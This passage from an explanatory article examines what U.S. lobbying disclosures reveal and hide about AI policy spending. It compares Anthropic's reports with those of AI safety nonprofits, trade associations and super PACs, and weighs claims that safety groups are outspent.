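A company's lobbying report shows who is paying, and a reader can usually infer the company's commercial interests from its business. It is much harder to find out what the company asked for. Anthropic's second-quarter report, in U.S. Senate records, lists seven lobbyists, more than a dozen bills and other measures, and contacts with both houses of Congress, the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments. But it describes the subject of the lobbying with phrases such as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight", which could apply to a company seeking either more oversight or less.

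A safety group's report also omits its position on each bill, and usually omits the source of its money as well. The Alliance for Secure AI Action is a nonprofit that favours AI regulation. Its report for the last quarter of 2025, also in U.S. Senate records, lists three lobbyists and seven measures, including the Chip Security Act, the GUARD Act and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Anthropic's report also lists those three bills. Neither report gives a position on them, so a reader cannot tell whether the company and the nonprofit were on the same side. The Alliance's report also does not show who paid for its work.

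Some safety groups have disclosed even less about what they wanted. In its third-quarter report for 2024, ARI described most of its lobbying as concerning "the responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". The only legislation it identified was a set of spending bills, and it named no affiliated organisation.

The reports show the past government jobs of lobbyists for both safety groups and AI companies. One of ARI's two lobbyists in that report had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and the other had worked at the White House budget office. Anthropic's team included a former White House liaison to the Senate. These job histories may be more useful than the list of bills for judging a lobbyist's access to officials.

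### Trade associations and industry nonprofits

Companies can also lobby through organisations whose reports seldom identify their backers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91 AI lobbyists, the most of any client in Public Citizen's study, and its reports do not have to name members that only pay dues.

The Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios. TechNet, another trade association, spent $440,000 in the second quarter. Adding these sums to the companies' totals would count some dues twice. A member's report does not show how much of its total went to each association or what the association did with the money.

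New associations can be active before they appear in any lobbying report. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, led by former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former representative Garret Graves, launched in November 2025 with members including Meta, Microsoft, Google, ExxonMobil and Andreessen Horowitz. It had not appeared in lobbying reports when Public Citizen published its study, though Public Citizen could identify members by other means.

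Industry-aligned nonprofits can hide their funders more completely. Build American AI, like ARI, does not have to name its donors, and its advertising may not appear in any lobbying report. Its parent super PAC, Leading the Future, names its donors. The super PAC had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat.

#### The Campaign Legal Center's total

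The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on money in politics, found in a September 2026 study that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits before the midterm elections. The Center compared these donations with the cryptocurrency industry's spending in earlier elections and described both as attempts to buy favourable policy.

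The study treats Anthropic and OpenAI as parts of one industry, which fits the Center's goal of ending the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend unlimited sums on elections. From that standpoint, a large donor is a problem whichever candidates it helps. But the $180 million is a poor measure of opposition to AI regulation, because some of the money came from people who want more regulation.

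The share of the total available for campaigns is also uncertain. If the total includes both of Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, about a fifth of the money came with a ban on using it to elect candidates.

### Why Anthropic is hard to classify

Anthropic supported SB 53 and has funded a nonprofit that promotes AI safeguards. It also sells AI models, belongs to the Data Center Coalition and lobbies for its own commercial interests. Its reports mix these aims without showing how much it spent on each.

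The timing of Anthropic's lobbying spending suggests that much of the recent increase was for self-defence. The company spent $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, during a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Its lobbyists listed military procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy" among their subjects, which Axios identified as the central issues in the dispute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that temporarily took Anthropic's models offline. Lobbying to lift such controls differs from lobbying for safety rules that would bind every developer, though a company in Anthropic's position might see the two as connected.

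Other lobbying subjects serve both safety and commercial purposes. Controls on exports of advanced chips could slow the development of dangerous systems abroad and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. So could rules against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The company may sincerely want such rules for both reasons, and its lobbying report could not show how much each one mattered.

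Any comparison depends heavily on how an analyst classifies Anthropic. If ARI spent $400,000 in the second quarter of 2026, which is only a guess based on its earlier average, the six companies in the opening comparison, including Anthropic, outspent it by about 42 to 1. Moving Anthropic to ARI's side lowers the ratio to about 6 to 1. Neither ratio is a good measure of the balance between supporters and opponents of safety laws, because the first treats every company as an opponent and the second treats Anthropic's procurement lobbying as safety advocacy.

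#### Shared lobbying firms

Anthropic and ARI have also hired some of the same firms. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists Lisa Kountoupes as a lobbyist on one of ARI's contracts, and her firm, Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, registered to lobby for Anthropic from 17 December 2025. Navigators Global has also registered to lobby for both, although Congress.wiki shows no reported spending by Anthropic with that firm.

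Sharing a lobbyist is weak evidence that ARI and Anthropic coordinate. Washington lobbying firms usually have many clients, and Issue One found that 31 outside lobbyists worked for two or more of the six big AI companies in the second quarter of 2026. A shared lobbyist could pass information between clients, but the reports would look the same either way. A filing that named Anthropic as an affiliated organisation would be better evidence. ARI's 2024 report does not name it, but that report predates the shared contract with Kountoupes's firm.

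### Are safety groups outspent, or a hidden network?

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action and is one of its registered lobbyists, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". He was speaking about both lobbying and campaign donations.

Steinhauser is right that the companies spend much more on federal lobbying. Meta spent about $19 million in the first nine months of 2026, several times ARI's total since 2024. Even setting aside companies with broad interests, OpenAI alone probably outspends any safety group whose total is known. But "all of the money" is an exaggeration, since Anthropic and the record companies also fund lobbying for some AI rules. POGO also noted that companies' positions vary.

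His claim is weaker for elections. By early November 2026, super PACs that favoured AI safety or opposed the industry had spent more than those on the industry's side. Safety advocates can therefore be far outspent on lobbying and still compete in campaigns, where a few large gifts make a bigger difference.

Critics describe the same groups as a rich network that hides its backers. ARI did grow quickly, with revenue rising from $502,000 in 2023 to $5.2 million in 2024, according to Lucidodata's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd*. Its sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, took in $4.6 million in 2024 and spent less than $1 million of it that year, according to Siviq. Together they received just under $10 million in 2024, or less if one gave money to the other.

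That revenue is large for two new policy groups and gives them room to expand, but it is only about half of what Meta spent on federal lobbying in nine months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the groups' revenue also has to pay for research, publicity and administration. Measured by revenue, the safety groups are tiny compared with Meta.

Public records identify ARI's largest known donor, Open Philanthropy Action Fund, but the donors behind most of Public First Action's money remain unknown. The donors to Build American AI, on the opposing side, are also unknown, so secrecy is not unique to safety groups. The main difference is between companies, which can lobby under their own names with money they earn, and nonprofit campaigns on either side, which need donors and can usually keep them secret by law.
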